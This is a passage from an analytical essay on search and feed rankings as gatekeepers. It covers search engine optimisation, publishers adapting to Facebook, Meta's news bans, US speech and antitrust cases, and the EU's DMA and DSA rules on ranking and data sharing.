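Ziewitz thinks that writing about algorithms follows the script of an "algorithmic drama" in two acts. In the first, algorithms appear as powerful actors that judge, make mistakes and exercise influence, often as the grammatical subject where one would expect a person. In the second, nobody can understand how they work, which writers tend to take as further proof of the algorithms' power. However, when historians and ethnographers study a particular case, they find engineers, databases, company routines and users' habits in place of a single actor. Ziewitz concludes that algorithms are so many different things that "there may not be a 'they' at all".

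This warning is useful for sentences such as "the algorithm buried the story", which hide the choice of what to reward and can make a company's policy sound like a natural event. Ziewitz goes further and suggests that simple claims about the consequences of "the algorithm" do not hold up under empirical study. The experiments on feeds count against this. When researchers randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the ranking without assuming that it has intentions. The claim has to name the comparison, because one like "algorithms control what we see" is too vague to test. Evidence can support a claim such as "X's ranking in the summer of 2023 showed people fewer posts from news organisations than chronological order did".

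Ziewitz's doubt is another reason to follow Nahon and call the company, not its algorithm, the gatekeeper. Even Wallace, who counts algorithms as gatekeepers, traces their criteria to the interests of the organisation that controls them.

### How pages and publishers adapt

Site owners try to make their pages rank higher by changing the pages or the links to them, which is called search engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless. For example, an owner might put the words that people search for into a page's title, because rankers use titles as a sign of what a page is about.

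People can also exploit the ranking rules. Search engines use the text of other sites' links to a page as evidence of its subject, so a page can rank highly for a phrase it does not contain. In a "Google bomb", many people agree to link to the same page with the same words, such as an insult, until a search for those words brings up that page.

The PageRank formula shows why owners also manufacture links. In the three-page web described earlier, nothing links to page B, which scores 0.05 while page A scores 0.46. Suppose B's owner creates ten new pages that link only to B, and changes B so that it links only to them. If the ranking used PageRank alone, B would rise from last place to first with a score of about 0.40, and A and C would fall to about 0.08 each. Search companies look for such patterns. Granka reports that Google had come to use more than 200 signals, partly to counter spammers,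 and the threat of manipulation is one reason companies keep the weights secret.

Rieder treats optimisation as part of the search process, which seems right, because a ranking depends on pages that people wrote with the ranking in mind. But site owners do not take part on equal terms. A firm that sells bird feeders can pay a specialist to study what raises a page's ranking, whereas a retired ornithologist with better information probably can't. Rieder thought commercial sites had already captured large parts of the results this way.

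*Isomorphism through algorithms* (Caplan and boyd, 2018) describes how news publishers reorganised their work around Facebook, changing much more than their titles. In 2013 Facebook's ranking favoured stories with many likes and comments, and sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy wrote emotional headlines that urged people to click and share. That October, Facebook announced that it was sending over 170 per cent more visitors to media sites than a year earlier. BuzzFeed reported a rise of 855 per cent.

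After Facebook turned against such headlines, Upworthy lost almost half the visitors it got from Facebook. Its co-founder Eli Pariser, the critic of filter bubbles, then changed how the site measured success to match Facebook's new emphasis on the time readers spent with a story.

Caplan and boyd explain this with a theory from the sociology of organisations. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations that depend on the same powerful body come to resemble it and one another, a process they called isomorphism. Some change under direct pressure, as Upworthy did, and others copy organisations that seem to be succeeding. In 2014 a report at *The New York Times* examined competitors such as BuzzFeed that had made audience figures part of their work, and Tribune Publishing later renamed itself "tronc" and presented itself as a technology company. Journalism training also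 began to put more emphasis on data and coding.

These examples fit the theory, but Caplan and boyd do not measure whether news outlets became more alike. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the change in journalism was due to Facebook in particular, and that some publishers responded much less than others. Newspapers also had other reasons to count readers, such as falling sales.

The history of Facebook's ranking suggests that the company decides what to favour, though it has often claimed that the ranking neutrally reflects what its users do. In about three years, Facebook redefined a good story several times, first by likes and comments, then by whether people kept interacting with a story later and by how long they spent reading it. In June 2016 it favoured posts from friends and family over those from publishers, whose traffic fell again. Users' tastes are unlikely to have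 changed so abruptly each time. Caplan and boyd compare the ranking to a bureaucracy, which also handles cases by rule and can seem to have nobody in charge, but Facebook itself kept changing the rules.

### The threat of invisibility

In 2012 the media scholar Taina Bucher gave a reason to see publishers' adaptation to rankings mainly as a sign of dependence. Publishers also seem to have some power over the result, since companies have to revise a ranking when publishers learn what ranks well.

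*Want to be on the top?* (Bucher, 2012) starts from the Panopticon, a prison design by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in which the cells circle a watchtower and prisoners cannot tell whether a guard is watching them. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that they would therefore behave as though someone always was, and so would largely police themselves. Bucher reverses this for Facebook, where users have more reason to fear that nobody is watching than that everyone is. She calls this the "threat of invisibility" and argues that it also disciplines people, because they learn to post what the ranking rewards.

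At the time Facebook used a system called EdgeRank. Any interaction with a post, such as a like or a comment, created an "edge", and the publicly known part of the formula was:

score = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

The sum runs over all the edges of a post. Affinity measures how often the viewer interacts with the person who created the edge. Weight depends on the kind of interaction, and a comment probably counted for more than a like. Time decay lowers the value of older edges. Bucher points out that this is circular, because people can like or comment on a friend's post only if they see it, and they see more of the friends whose posts they have already liked.

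In March and April 2011, Bucher measured how scarce visibility was by comparing the ranked and chronological feeds of her own account. On one day in April, friends and pages had produced 280 stories, and the ranked feed showed 45, or 16 per cent. Some of the 45 were items that Facebook had composed itself, such as a notice that one friend had commented on another's photo. Allowing for these, Bucher estimated that a story had about a 12 per cent chance of appearing, which is close to the tenth or so of his copy that Mr. Gates printed. In another sample of 42 posts, only three of her friends' stories had appeared without any likes or comments.

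This is one person's account, and it shows what Facebook selected rather than how anybody reacted. The comparison with the Panopticon also holds only if people know about the threat. Prisoners can see the tower, but Tufekci later cited a study in which most Facebook users did not know that an algorithm selected their posts. People who think their friends are ignoring them may try harder or give up, but they are not obeying a rule they have worked out. Bucher concedes that many ordinary users may be unaware of the algorithm, and her best evidence of adaptation concerns businesses, which had begun to hire specialists in "News Feed optimisation".

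Van Dalen offers more direct evidence about people who publish for a living. He analysed 96 online articles from 2019 in which influencers, marketing experts and journalists discussed Instagram's algorithms. The writers advised people to adjust when they posted, to post more of what had done well before, and in some cases to delete a post that had not become popular within an hour. One writer called marketers "dangerously dependent" on constantly changing algorithms.

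The less gloomy articles treated the ranking as an opportunity or promised to help readers beat it. One method was to join a "pod", a group whose members agree to like and comment on each other's posts so that the ranking will promote them. Van Dalen doubts that this gives people much control. Members have to spend time on other people's posts and may have to praise things they dislike. Much of the extra attention comes from the pod rather than from customers, and Instagram may restrict members' accounts if it notices. A few articles told readers to stop worrying about the algorithm and make things their followers would enjoy, which is roughly what the ranking rewarded.

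None of the 96 articles urged anyone to leave Instagram. Van Dalen takes this as a sign that resistance stays within limits the platform sets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who had given up on Instagram are unlikely to write guides to succeeding there. Readers may also have ignored the articles' advice, but the articles do indicate what professionals thought they had to do. If those professionals are right, the threat of invisibility affects what the public can read, since an influencer who expects a subject to do badly has a reason to avoid it.

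Bucher thought users also had some power over EdgeRank, because its results depended partly on their data. In a later study based on tweets and interviews with 25 ordinary users, Bucher (2016) goes further, arguing that people's ideas about how the algorithm works help to shape it. For example, someone who believes that Facebook hides posts without comments may comment on a friend's post to help it. That comment then becomes data for the ranking, whether or not the belief was correct.

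Publishers and Facebook influenced each other, but very unequally. When Facebook changed a formula, Upworthy had to change its headlines and its definition of success. Facebook responded to publishers' behavior, but it could choose when and how, and few publishers were in a position to refuse its changes. In Nahon's terms, they could produce information but had few alternatives and little political power.

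### One gate after another

In White's study, a story had already passed several gates before it reached Mr. Gates. Stories now pass through more gates, in no fixed order. Wallace tries to model this by dividing each gatekeeper's work into three stages: getting access to information, selecting and framing some of it, and choosing where to publish it. Journalists, amateurs, strategic professionals and algorithms differ at every stage. Journalists can often reach officials and experts and can publish on their employer's site. Amateurs follow their own interests and usually depend on someone else's platform.

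The platform's mechanism then determines how many people see the item. Under a centralised mechanism, an authority such as a newspaper makes it visible to a large audience at once, while under a decentralised one it becomes widely visible only if many other people select it too. On Reddit, for example, a single vote makes almost no difference, but a few thousand can put a post in front of millions.

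Suppose a woman films a flood in her street and posts the video on X. She has access to the event because she lives there, and she uses X because she has no newspaper to publish in. Hundreds of people share the video. A reporter notices it, confirms the location, asks the fire service for a comment and publishes a story. Readers post the story on Facebook, some adding complaints about the council, and Google ranks it for people who search for the town. Each of these steps can change what the item seems to be about. Wallace adds that the item's route also affects how people receive it, because they are more inclined to trust a story from a known news organisation than the same claim from a stranger.

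The model describes such cases well and explains why there is often no good way to single out one gatekeeper. It is less useful for comparing the gatekeepers' power. If the woman, the reporter, the council's critics and Google are all gatekeepers, the word no longer distinguishes someone who passes on a link from a company that ranks billions of pages. The model also gives Facebook's ranking two roles. Wallace lists it as an algorithmic gatekeeper, but it is also how the platform makes other people's selections visible.

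Wallace doubts that decentralised selection gives users much power, because the platform's owner chooses the mechanism. He writes that if Twitter picked the recipients of each tweet by hand, its users could no longer act as gatekeepers for their followers. An engagement ranking automates much of that choice. A user can choose to share a story, but the company's software determines which followers are likely to see it.

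The media scholar Axel Bruns calls what such users do "gatewatching" rather than gatekeeping. They watch what news organisations publish and pass on the items they think deserve more attention. In *Networked News Publics, Disrupted*, Bruns describes this as haphazard when one person does it but powerful when thousands do, since together they can bring a neglected report or an unknown reporter to prominence without any plan. During the Arab Spring, users did this with news of the protests that state media were trying to discredit. Highly partisan groups now use the same methods to spread disinformation. Bruns attributes this mostly to people rather than technology, although he does not absolve the platforms.

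Gatewatching still depends on what the platform allows. From 2016, Meta encouraged publishers to post news as video, and many newsrooms hired video editors and built production teams. Meta later abruptly began to discourage news altogether. Neither the journalists nor the people who shared their work had asked for these changes.

Meta then went further by blocking news in two countries. The Australian government wanted large platforms to share advertising revenue with news publishers, and from 18 to 26 February 2021 Meta blocked news links on Facebook there. The block also affected state health departments and the Bureau of Meteorology. Canada drew up a similar law, and Meta began a ban there in August 2023 that was still in force when Bruns wrote. Reporters kept writing stories and many users would have kept sharing them, but Meta alone could stop the news from circulating on its platform.

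The bans show that Meta can fairly be called a gatekeeper, even though it judges hardly any posts individually. Its managers could exclude an entire category of information, which is a broader decision than any Mr. Gates made. They have the same power when they let the ranking run as usual. Users and those whose posts are ranked also affect what gets through, but neither group can suspend the ranking rule. Governments influence the decision too, since Meta imposed both bans in response to legislation.

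The ban did not cut Canadians off from news, because they could still visit news sites directly, but few seem to have replaced the news they lost. Bruns cites a Public Media Alliance report of a 43 per cent fall in overall engagement with news, with disproportionate losses for small and local outlets. Only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the ban. Bruns suspects that most of the others either paid little attention to news before or now see partisan sites that the ban missed and don't notice the difference. The 22 per cent figure alone cannot establish either explanation, but it fits Tufekci's observation that people have trouble noticing what a feed leaves out.

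## Editorial rights, secrecy and proposals for outside control

If companies are responsible for their ranking rules, outsiders may reasonably want some control over those rules. Critics have proposed requiring companies to publish their rules, treat all sites neutrally, share data with competitors or answer to a regulator. In the United States, many of these proposals conflict with the companies' claim that ranking is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects from government interference.

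### Ranking as speech

Goldman, who hoped personalisation would give more sites a chance to rank first, also defends search engine bias in general. He argues that search engines, like other media companies, have to choose what to present. An engine with no bias would be useless because spammers would fill its results. If an engine's bias stops serving searchers, they will leave, so regulators are more likely to make results worse than better.

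Judge Mehta's ruling that Google illegally maintained a monopoly weakens the part of this defence that relies on users being able to leave, but does not affect the claim about editing. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Supporters of the law pointed out that few cities still had competing newspapers, but the Court held that even a newspaper with a local monopoly keeps its right to choose what to print.

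A federal court in Oklahoma applied similar reasoning to search in *Search King v. Google* (2003). Search King arranged advertising on other companies' websites and charged more for sites with a high PageRank, a score Google displayed in its browser toolbar. In 2002 Google lowered Search King's own score, and Search King sued, arguing that PageRank came from a mathematical formula and so could be right or wrong. The judge replied that the procedure was objective but its result was an opinion about a site's significance, which nobody could prove false. On this reasoning, Google would have won even if it had acted out of malice.

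*Zhang v. Baidu* (2014) was closer to gatekeeping in the old sense. Eight New Yorkers who wrote and campaigned for democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu, alleging that it left their work out of results shown in the United States. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice even if it was political.

Companies have also described their results as almost the opposite of opinion. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders wrote that its search results were "unbiased and objective". If that is true, it is hard to see how the results could also be the opinion that the Oklahoma court protected.

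Search results can, in a limited sense, be both unbiased and a matter of opinion. A restaurant critic who refuses free meals and judges every kitchen by the same standards is unbiased, though her reviews are still opinions. She would be misleading her readers if she secretly owned one of the restaurants. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann suggests a similar test in *Speech Engines* (2014), which compares a search engine to an adviser. Advice is not false just because someone disagrees with it, but an adviser is dishonest if he recommends what he believes is worse for the client. A court could punish that dishonesty without deciding which page deserves to be first, though it would need evidence of what the company believed, such as internal emails.

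### *Moody v. NetChoice* and what it left open

The Supreme Court considered social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, partly in response to complaints that the platforms suppressed conservative views. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as private messages.

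Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, also told the lower courts how to treat the main feeds. When Facebook or YouTube applies its own content standards to decide which posts to show and how prominently, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. A state cannot override those choices just because it wants a better balance of opinions. Three justices considered this guidance non-binding.

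The opinion does not cover feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. This exception could matter a great deal, because engagement ranking consists largely of predicting behaviour. But platforms usually combine it with rules against certain kinds of post, and the Court did not explain how to treat feeds that do both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like may deserve less protection. If she is right, platforms' free speech claim is weakest for the part of the system that does most of the selecting. The Court did not decide how any of this applies to search engines.

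Platforms that claim their rankings as speech also take a legal risk. A statute, Section 230, protects them from liability for what other people post, but not for what they say themselves. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to the girl. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, as *Moody* implies, Section 230 does not protect the company from liability for them.

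Other courts have disagreed or avoided a general answer. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), an appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 protected Facebook against a claim that its algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court regarded arranging other people's posts as an ordinary part of publishing. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), which concerned California's limits on personalised feeds for children, an appeals court in San Francisco held that whether such a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. Platforms therefore can't count on having both an editor's rights and a conduit's immunity, though some courts have granted them both.

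### What companies could disclose

Introna and Nissenbaum wanted search engines to disclose exactly how they index and rank pages. Site owners would then know why their sites rank where they do, and searchers could learn what the results favour. Granka thinks the benefits would be small, because textbooks already explain the general principles and few searchers would look up the details, though spammers would study them closely.

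Granka also objects that publishing algorithms would destroy competition. If several engines used the same algorithm, searchers would gain nothing by trying another engine, and a site that ranked badly on one would rank badly on all.

Spam is a strong reason to keep the exact ranking weights secret, since a site owner who knows the formula can manufacture links to suit it. But secrecy favours owners who can pay specialists to work out the rules by experiment.

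The objection about competition is less convincing. A company with Google's code but without its index and click records could not reproduce its results. X has published much of its ranking code, and other platforms have not become copies of X. Most sites also already depend on a single ranking, since Google has had more than 90 per cent of the European search market for decades, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

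Some kinds of disclosure avoid both objections. A company can publish the aims of its rankings without the weight it gives each factor, as Google does in its guidelines for assessors. Since 2020, EU law has required search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings and the relative importance of each, but it exempts details that would help people manipulate the results. These descriptions reveal little to spammers, but they may also be too general to help honest website owners.

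A company can also tell owners when its staff have penalised their sites by hand, as Google already does. An honest owner can then fix the fault or appeal, while a spammer learns only that Google has noticed. This does not help owners whose sites an algorithm has demoted without staff review.

The most promising options are to let independent auditors inspect the ranking system in confidence and to give researchers data on what people were shown. Poudel and colleagues could not tell whether Google had left a hashtag out of its index or just ranked it low, and Bagchi and colleagues had to estimate how Meta's emergency measures had affected its feed. An auditor with access to the company's records could have answered both questions without publishing anything useful to spammers. But the public would have to trust the auditor, and they have less reason to if the company chooses and pays that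 auditor.

### Neutral between which sites?

Foundem, a British price comparison site run by Shivaun and Adam Raff, almost disappeared from Google's results in 2006, though it still ranked well on other search engines. Google regarded sites with little original content as poor results. The Raffs noted that Google had its own price comparison service, and in 2009 they complained to the European Commission. Adam Raff also published a newspaper article calling for "search neutrality", by which he meant results that were "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance".

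In *Algorithmic Neutrality* (2023), the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown examined what neutrality is and whether it is possible, using search engines as the main example. Raff's definition suggests that an engine is neutral if only relevance affects its rankings. But relevance itself involves choices that this definition doesn't settle. People who search for "garden birds" may want to identify a bird, attract birds or buy a feeder, and the engine's designers have to decide how much of the first page each group should get. They also have to decide which mistakes are worse, such as promoting a quack's medical advice or burying a correct page by an unknown author.

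If neutrality means making no such choices, no search engine can be neutral. But a search engine can be neutral in a more modest sense if the company makes these choices for the searcher's benefit and ignores who owns a page or who has paid.

Grimmelmann examined eight versions of search neutrality in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) and found none that would work as a general principle. Search engines can't treat all sites equally, because their purpose is to rank them. They can't be objective if different searchers want different things. Protecting sites from sudden losses of traffic would make it harder for better sites to replace them. Grimmelmann's main complaint is that advocates of neutrality protect websites when they should protect users. Someone shopping for a camera, for example, may be glad that Google demotes a page that is just another list of search results.

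In its 2017 *Google Shopping* decision, the Commission avoided most of these problems by focusing on the narrower question of whether Google favoured its own price-comparison service. Google displayed its own comparisons in a prominent box with pictures and exempted them from the algorithms that demoted rival services. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for exempting itself, but stated that it did not object to the demotions as such. Regulators can check for such an exemption without knowing what the ideal ranking would be.

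The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024, nearly fifteen years after the Raffs complained and long after they had closed Foundem in 2016. Such slow enforcement was one reason for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that sets rules for the largest platforms in advance. It bans them from ranking their own services more favourably than other companies', and the Commission can enforce the ban without first proving that the practice harms competition.

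In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Google had already started testing changes to its results pages, but a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) issued the same day as the fine complained that nobody yet knew how compliance would work in practice.

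AI-generated answers will make this rule harder to apply. A box of Google's hotel listings clearly competes with other hotel sites, but a paragraph that Google writes about a hotel could be either a search result or a rival to the pages it summarises. When the Commission announced the fine, it was still discussing with Google how the ruling should apply to AI Overviews.

Even if the rule works perfectly, it will not help the site about local birds. Google has no bird site of its own, so it can rank this one four-hundredth without favouring itself.

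### Opening the index

Rieder doubted that anyone could write a law requiring fairer rankings. Someone would have to decide which values the fair algorithm should serve, and commercial sites would quickly adapt to it. He therefore proposed in 2005 that search companies let the public run its own ranking programs on the companies' indexes and computers. An ornithological society, for example, might write one that ignores links and favours pages with original observations.

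Rieder compares this to a French rule that makes television networks invest part of their revenue in cinema. Search companies would set aside part of their computing power for programs written by the public, and respected civic organisations could recommend the best ones. The companies could still sell advertising and keep their own algorithms secret, so Granka's objections to disclosure would not apply. However, the proposal relies on people making the effort to choose a ranking, and most searchers never go past the first page of results.

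Twenty years later, an American court ordered Google to share some of its data, though for a different purpose. Mehta decided on the remedies for Google's monopoly in September 2025, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the details in December. Google has to give qualified competitors three things:

- a list of the pages in its index, with the dates when it first saw and last crawled each one, a spam score and a note of duplicates
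- data about users' behaviour that it uses to build two of its models, supplied at least twice
- its ranked search results, under a five-year licence, for up to 40 per cent of a competitor's American queries in the first year and a falling share after that

The list would tell a competitor which addresses are worth visiting, but the competitor would still have to crawl the pages itself, and some owners might block its crawler. The falling limit on ranked results should push competitors to build their own search engines instead of reselling Google's results. Google does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals.

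Rieder wanted to give the public more ways to see the web, whereas the court wanted to restore competition, and this difference affects who gets access. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a qualified competitor must have a plan to invest and compete, meet security standards and show every year that it still intends to compete. An ornithological society would not qualify, but companies that offer AI chatbots can, because the court found that chatbots were becoming a competitive threat to ordinary search. A new competitor might rank pages by much the same criteria as Google, in which case the remedy would increase competition without giving anyone a different view of the web.

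### Access to the user

In 2015, Natali Helberger and colleagues, who study media law and communication, argued that the bottleneck in digital media is access to users rather than access to information. Cable television regulators worried about getting programmes onto a limited number of channels. On the web, anyone can publish, but publishers struggle to reach people whose attention a search engine or platform already has. Helberger and colleagues therefore argued that regulators should look at the relationship between the gatekeeper and its users, including how freely users can choose.

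This helps in assessing the American remedies, since a rival with excellent data still has to persuade people to try it. Evidence at the trial indicated that Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. The judgment bans exclusive contracts and limits agreements about defaults to one year, but Google may still pay to be the default. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that Mehta feared banning payments would hurt the companies that receive them, such as small browser developers, and could raise phone prices. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to require screens on which users choose a search engine.

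Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in the case, thinks these remedies are far too weak. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that the courts found Google had broken the law but left it with its "competitive weapons". If Helberger and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, the payments matter more than the data. But AI chatbots attracted huge numbers of users without being the default search engine on any phone, so a new kind of product can sometimes get past the bottleneck.

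Both sides have appealed. In May 2026, Google asked the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The government wants the court to uphold the ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

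Google also asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do, but he left Google free to ask again, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google later told him that the government's plans for carrying out the remedies went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The two sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, so the remedies may change before anyone can tell whether they work.

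### Europe's version, and the trouble with rare queries

The DMA also requires Google to share search data, and the Commission specified how in July 2026. From January 2027, Google must offer other search engines, including chatbots that search the web, anonymised records of what people searched for, which results they saw, where those results ranked, and what they clicked on. The price covers Google's costs plus a limited return. Google can keep its algorithm secret, as in the United States.

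A competitor can learn from such records which results satisfied people, but the most useful records are also the hardest to share safely. Every search engine has seen plenty of queries for "weather", so Google's advantage is greatest for rare queries, such as one that combines the name of a village with a species of warbler. Rare queries are also the most likely to identify a person. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records without users' names, and journalists still identified some of the users from their searches.

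The European Commission says that Google's first offer removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries, which made the data almost worthless to competitors. The new rules still remove unusually long queries and those that contain rare terms. They also place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. A search for the village and its warbler may well disappear from the data. Competitors could then get better at answering common queries but remain behind on the narrow ones that give small sites their best chance.

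In September 2026, Google appealed the European Commission's order to share search history data under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It objected that it would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization", as quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). It also asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

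Others worry that Google has too much control over the process. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal analysis that largely welcomes the decision, points out that the payments are trivial for Google compared with the competition, so Google has good reason to delay or to make the data less useful. Google also assesses which applicants are eligible. Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and those that have done business there for less than two years also need over €50 million in investment, which could exclude a brilliant search engine with little money.

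Recipients must also pass independent audits before they receive the data and every year afterwards. The search company DuckDuckGo has asked who will check the figures Google reports on its costs and on how it filters the data, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). The question is fair because excessive filtering made the first offer useless.

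### "Gatekeeper" as a legal status

The DMA has made "gatekeeper" an official title, but with a different meaning from Lewin's or White's, as it mainly concerns trade. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes gatekeepers as large platforms that provide "an important gateway between business users and consumers". The law normally presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has a very high turnover or market value and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Scholars had already called Google a gatekeeper because of its role in practice when the Commission gave it the legal title in September 2023.

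A company can be a gatekeeper in the scholarly sense but not the legal one, or the reverse. In October 2024, the Commission decided that X was not a gatekeeper under the DMA because it was not an important enough gateway for businesses to reach consumers. Yet X's ranking affects how much news people see, which is gatekeeping in White's sense. The hotel booking site Booking.com is a gatekeeper under the DMA, although it has little influence on what the public knows about politics.

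The EU regulates the selection of information mainly through another 2022 law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its rules on "recommender systems" cover feeds and other software that suggests or orders content. Platforms must explain the main criteria these systems use and any options people have for changing those criteria. Small companies are exempt from this duty.

Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Every year they must assess whether their services endanger, among other things, public debate or elections, and reduce any serious risks they find. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The DSA therefore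 relies mostly on kinds of disclosure that avoid Granka's objections.

The option without profiling gives users a real choice, but it may come too late to change much for those who keep following accounts the algorithm introduced them to, as the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests. The duty to reduce risks reaches further, since it could require a company to change the ranking for everyone. It is also the vaguest duty, because the company must itself judge what endangers public debate. A regulator who disagrees could end up deciding which lawful opinions should be less visible. The Supreme Court objected to something similar in the Texas law, though the EU does not follow American rules on free speech.

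In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading users about verified accounts, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. These matters were more straightforward than how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender system to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok. The following month it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations.

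Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had to look for them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when reopened. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to make the option easy to find and to save each user's choice. The order applied only to users in the Netherlands and did not restrict how Meta ranked posts for those who kept the profiled feed.

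## What control over visibility means for public knowledge

Laws such as the DSA require companies to protect public debate but don't specify what a good ranking would do for it. One approach is to ask when a public, rather than one person, knows something. An engineer who has inspected a bridge may know that it is unsafe, but the town doesn't know until the news has reached other people and they have good reason to believe it. Experiments on search and feeds mostly measure who sees what. Philosophers and sociologists have argued more about what gives people good reason to believe what they see, and whether a ranking can provide it.

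### Does a high rank certify a page?

In *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), Gillespie argues that the algorithms that rank information are "producing and certifying knowledge". Nobody can check most of what they learn, so every society relies on some procedure for selecting information and deciding what to trust. His examples include credentialed experts, the scientific method, common sense and the word of God. Search engines and feeds now do part of this work with what he calls public relevance algorithms. Each procedure contains assumptions about what knowledge is. PageRank, for example, treats links as signs of importance.

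He lists six aspects of them that can have political consequences:

- *Patterns of inclusion* are choices about what the algorithm has to work with. In 2009 Amazon accidentally classified more than 57,000 gay-friendly books as "adult", and they vanished from its sales rankings, which ignored adult titles.
- *Cycles of anticipation* are companies' attempts to predict what users want. The recommendation service Hunch boasted that it could predict people's preferences with 80 to 85 per cent accuracy from their answers to five questions.
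- *The evaluation of relevance* depends on criteria that outsiders can't see. Twitter published lists of "trending" terms without ever defining "trending".
- *The promise of algorithmic objectivity* is the assurance that a technical procedure is impartial. When people asked Google to alter its results, it regularly replied that nobody must tamper with the algorithm.
- *Entanglement with practice* is the way people and algorithms adapt to each other. Some teenagers added unrelated brand names to their Facebook posts, hoping that Facebook would then show the posts to more friends.
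- *Calculated publics* are groups that an algorithm puts together. When Amazon recommends a book that "customers like you" bought, the reader cannot find out who those customers are.

The promise of objectivity matters most for certification, because people have less reason to trust a ranking they think somebody has interfered with. Google did interfere at times. It changed its image results after complaints about a racist doctored picture of Michelle Obama, and refused to complete queries naming certain file-sharing services. Gillespie compares Google's promise with the objectivity that journalists claim. Journalists also follow routines that readers don't see, which limit personal judgement without removing it. But newspapers base their promise on training and professional norms, while search companies base theirs on the idea that a machine has no opinions.

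Gillespie adds that calling a ranking biased assumes there is an unbiased one to compare it with. Since none exists, he thinks disputes about rankings have "no solid ground". That goes too far. There may be no single correct order for pages about vaccines, but if someone looks up the dose of a medicine and the top result gives a fatal one, the ranking is wrong by any standard. His argument is stronger against companies that describe their own ranking as simply objective.

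Calculated publics affect what people think they know about one another. Through its Trends list, Twitter told users what their city or country was talking about. Twitter had records of all its users, whereas a pollster relies on a small sample that may not represent the population. But Twitter did not design the list as an accurate measurement. The formula took account of how fast a term was rising and whether it had trended before, so a subject that millions of people discussed every day might never appear. If officials or journalists cite the list as evidence of what Americans care about, people start to mistake the formula's output for public opinion.

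In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) uses agonistic pluralism, a political theory that regards lasting conflict as a normal part of democracy, to examine calculated publics. On that view, a list of trending terms is flawed because it shows which subjects won attention but hides the contest between them.

The idea that being shown first certifies a page as reliable is more doubtful. Someone who searches for the Flat Earth Society will probably get the society's own site first, and will not take this as evidence that the earth is flat. The top position means only that this is probably the page the searcher wanted. A rank would certify a page only if it reflected some judgement of the page's reliability and readers understood it that way.

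Readers seem to treat a ranking as an endorsement only to a limited extent. If Draws and colleagues are right, a ranking influences belief more by determining what people read than by making it seem trustworthy. Gillespie's claim fits better where a company adds words of its own, such as "top stories", and best where it writes the answer. A generated answer is itself an assertion, and a reader who opens none of the sources is relying on the company alone for its accuracy.

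### The search engine as a surrogate expert

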